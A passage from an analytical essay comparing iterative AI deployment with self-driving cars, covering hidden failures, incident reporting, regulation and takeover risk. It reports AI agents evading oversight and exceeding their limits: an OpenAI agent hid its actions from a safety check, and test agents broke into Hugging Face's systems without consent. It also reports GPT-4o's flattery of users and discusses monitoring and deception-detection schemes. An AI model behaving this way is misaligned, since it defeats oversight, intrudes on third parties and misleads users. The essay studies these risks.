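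OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't tell how strong this evidence is. By the rule of three, 1,000 sessions without a serious evasion would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 333. Waymo's freeway correction also seemed to hold for three months before its cars entered closed lanes again.

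All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment. The episode does show the loop working, since the company found a fault that testing had missed, paused the deployment to correct it, and then resumed. But only OpenAI's staff used the agent, under monitoring. The closest equivalent in the car industry is testing with a safety driver, which nearly everyone supports. The episode is therefore weak evidence for releasing imperfect systems to the public.

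### Who notices, and what they can count

In both cases somebody noticed the failure quickly, but AI failures are often much less visible. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal checks, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases doctors had already identified.

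A robotaxi that hits a utility pole leaves visible damage, but when a prediction tool misses a case of sepsis, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient, and someone has to go back through the records to find the error. Heavier use does not help with this kind of failure. If users report only one in 1,000 occurrences of the fault that appears 50 times a week, the developer will receive a report about every 20 weeks, after about 1,000 failures.

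Narayanan and Kapoor accept this limit. They contrast transport, where harm is fairly easy to trace to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

Exposure is also harder to count for AI than for cars. Robotaxi companies can count their miles, even if some don't publish them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, for most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the developer knows how many people use a system or how many conversations they have with it.

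They tried to measure one kind of harm anyway, conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. A public database of AI incidents held two such reports for 2024, each about one death. For 2025 it held 12, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Much of that increase presumably comes from three entries that each summarised many cases. One of these was based on figures OpenAI released about its users, so the recorded harm may have risen partly because OpenAI published those figures.

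Even for cars, press reports alone would give a poor picture. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in a database of such reports between July 2014 and February 2025. On average, reports appeared 170 days after the event, and more than half of the months had no recorded incidents. They could compare these data with the collision reports that California requires, but most other AI systems have no such record.

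### How far the harm spreads

A car can injure only the people in or near it. Even the worst stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan each stayed within one city and ended within a day or so. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo argues that driving is a harder problem than chatbots because a chatbot's user can refresh the page after a bad answer. He told Axios, "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh [in] physical AI."

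This is true of many chatbot answers but less true of agents, which act on the world as cars do. OpenAI quickly closed its agent's public submission, but other benchmark participants had already seen the method. At least six later record-setting entries cite it, and a rival company's AI model read and built on it. The method was useful and nobody was hurt, but if the agent had published something dangerous, closing the submission would not have stopped it from spreading either.

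In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm appears to have been limited, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI's account of its paused agent came out about a week after the attack and doesn't mention the attack. The advice to start with a small, monitored deployment relies on failures staying inside that deployment, but this one reached another company's systems.

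### A task that keeps changing

Waymo decides where its cars drive, so it knew it was entering a new operating domain when it added freeways. A chatbot's users can change its task without telling anyone. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery about a business plan is a nuisance, but it is dangerous in a conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality. Earlier experience with the model was therefore a poor guide to how much harm its flattery could do.

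The developer also changes the task each time it gives a model new tools or lets it work for longer. Bishop and Bloomfield's advice to treat a new mode of use as untested would then apply to almost every major release.

### Behaviour under test

Engineers can usually assume that a car drives the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In 2015, however, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. People wrote that software deliberately, but the worry with a trained model is that it could learn to behave well only when observed, without anyone intending it.

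In one task, OpenAI's long-running agent took steps to hide what it was doing from a safety check. The company found out because the agent explained this openly in its comments to the user and in the written reasoning that OpenAI can read. If a model also concealed its reasoning, good test results and a period without known incidents after release would be weaker evidence of safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an "engineering problem". They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put safeguards outside the model that don't depend on its honesty. Waymo's separate safety layer is a safeguard of this last kind, but it does not have to stop software that tries to evade it.

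### Reports and orders to stop

The reporting rules for AI are much narrower than those NHTSA and California apply to robotaxis. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but doesn't require authorities to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a few developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI.

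The GPT-4o update would not have met the threshold in California's law, had the law been in force, even though it reached hundreds of millions of people and, by OpenAI's own account, raised concerns about mental health. Users could see for themselves that the model flattered them, but they learned that expert testers had raised doubts before the release only because OpenAI chose to explain what had happened.

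Governments also differ in their power to order a halt. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. California requires a permit to run a driverless car but not to release an AI model, so it can't halt a model by suspending a permit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsafe car companies fail partly because they are under constant threat of losing their licence. Where AI companies don't need a licence, the argument depends on lawsuits and lost customers, and customers may like a harmful product, as GPT-4o's early testers did.

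### Failures that allow no second attempt

Some critics think the comparison with cars does not hold for very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who build AI smarter than humans will, by default, lose control of it (AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025)). Learning from a failure requires someone to survive it. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* distinguishes a period of AI development when people can observe and correct failures from one when "failure kills the observer".

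*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* illustrates this with vehicles. Someone who builds the first engine-driven carriage and forgets the brakes may kill the driver, but the next builder will add them. If AI developers make a comparable mistake with a system that can overpower humanity, no one will get to build a corrected version.

OpenAI's answer, that progress is gradual, does not fully meet this objection. Even if AI improves in small steps, at some step a system becomes able to take over, and the developer's methods have to work then, even though nobody has tried them under those conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), ties this moment to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

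*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several replies about what people can learn before then. Carlsmith writes that developers still learn from failures short of catastrophe, and that they might catch AI systems trying to take over. Sam Marks expects that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an organisation would give a system important responsibilities only after it had proved reliable in lesser ones, so an agent that took its instructions too literally or ignored the law would fail long before that.

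OpenAI's pause in 2026 fits these replies quite well. The misbehaviour appeared in a system that was still easy to stop, the agent was open about what it was doing, and the company stopped it. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because the agents could do serious damage before anyone had shown them to be reliable.

The disagreement is about whether a dangerous system's danger would be noticeable while the system was still weak. Self-driving cars can't settle that, because they would gain nothing by hiding their faults and could not overpower anyone. They do provide some evidence about how well a safety record carries over to new conditions. Waymo's long record on city streets did not carry over to closed freeway lanes, which favours the critics. But Waymo could take its cars off the freeway and try again, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody will be able to withdraw a dangerous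 AI system and try again.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives another reason not to take much comfort from successful corrections. If people can see a problem and keep working on it, they will probably solve it, so any catastrophe is likely to come from a problem that iteration did not fix. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* recommends taking much smaller steps into untested conditions. This resembles the "confidence bootstrapping" that researchers have proposed for cars, and it is useful advice whichever side is right.

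### Predictions to check

If AI systems improve after release the way self-driving cars have, the driving record suggests several things researchers could look for over the next few years.

1. **Frequent, visible failures will decline faster than rare or concealed ones.** Code that does not run should improve quickly, because the user sees the error at once. Bad medical or personal advice should improve more slowly. To check this, auditors would need to apply the same tests to successive models and sample real conversations, since complaints alone would make the unnoticed failures look rare. If both kinds declined at the same rate, failures in AI would be easier to find than the comparison with cars suggests.

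2. **Corrected failures will return when models gain new tasks.** Waymo's problem with closed lanes came with a new kind of road, and OpenAI's agent got into trouble when it worked for longer than earlier models. Developers could keep the tests that they build from each incident and run them again whenever a model gets new tools, more time or more independence. A model that kept passing them in real use, as well as in the original test, would count against this prediction.

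3. **Failures that users like will last longest.** Sycophancy is the obvious candidate. If the prediction is right, an independent reader will often mark down conversations that the user rated highly, and the gap will shrink only at companies that train and test their models on something other than approval.

4. **Harm will come in bursts after updates.** Because everyone uses the same few models, a bad release should produce many similar incidents within days, as the GPT-4o update did. Incident databases could test this if they recorded which version of a model was involved. Sending updates to a small group first should reduce the bursts, but only for faults that the company knows how to measure.

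5. **If Marks is right, clumsy deception will come before skilful deception.** Developers should then keep finding failed attempts in their weaker models. Later on, a fall in the number they find could mean that models deceive less or that they hide it better. To tell these apart, a developer could plant known cases of deception among a monitor's ordinary work and measure how many it catches. If it keeps catching nearly all of them while finding fewer real ones, the models are probably improving, provided that the planted cases resemble what a more capable model would do.
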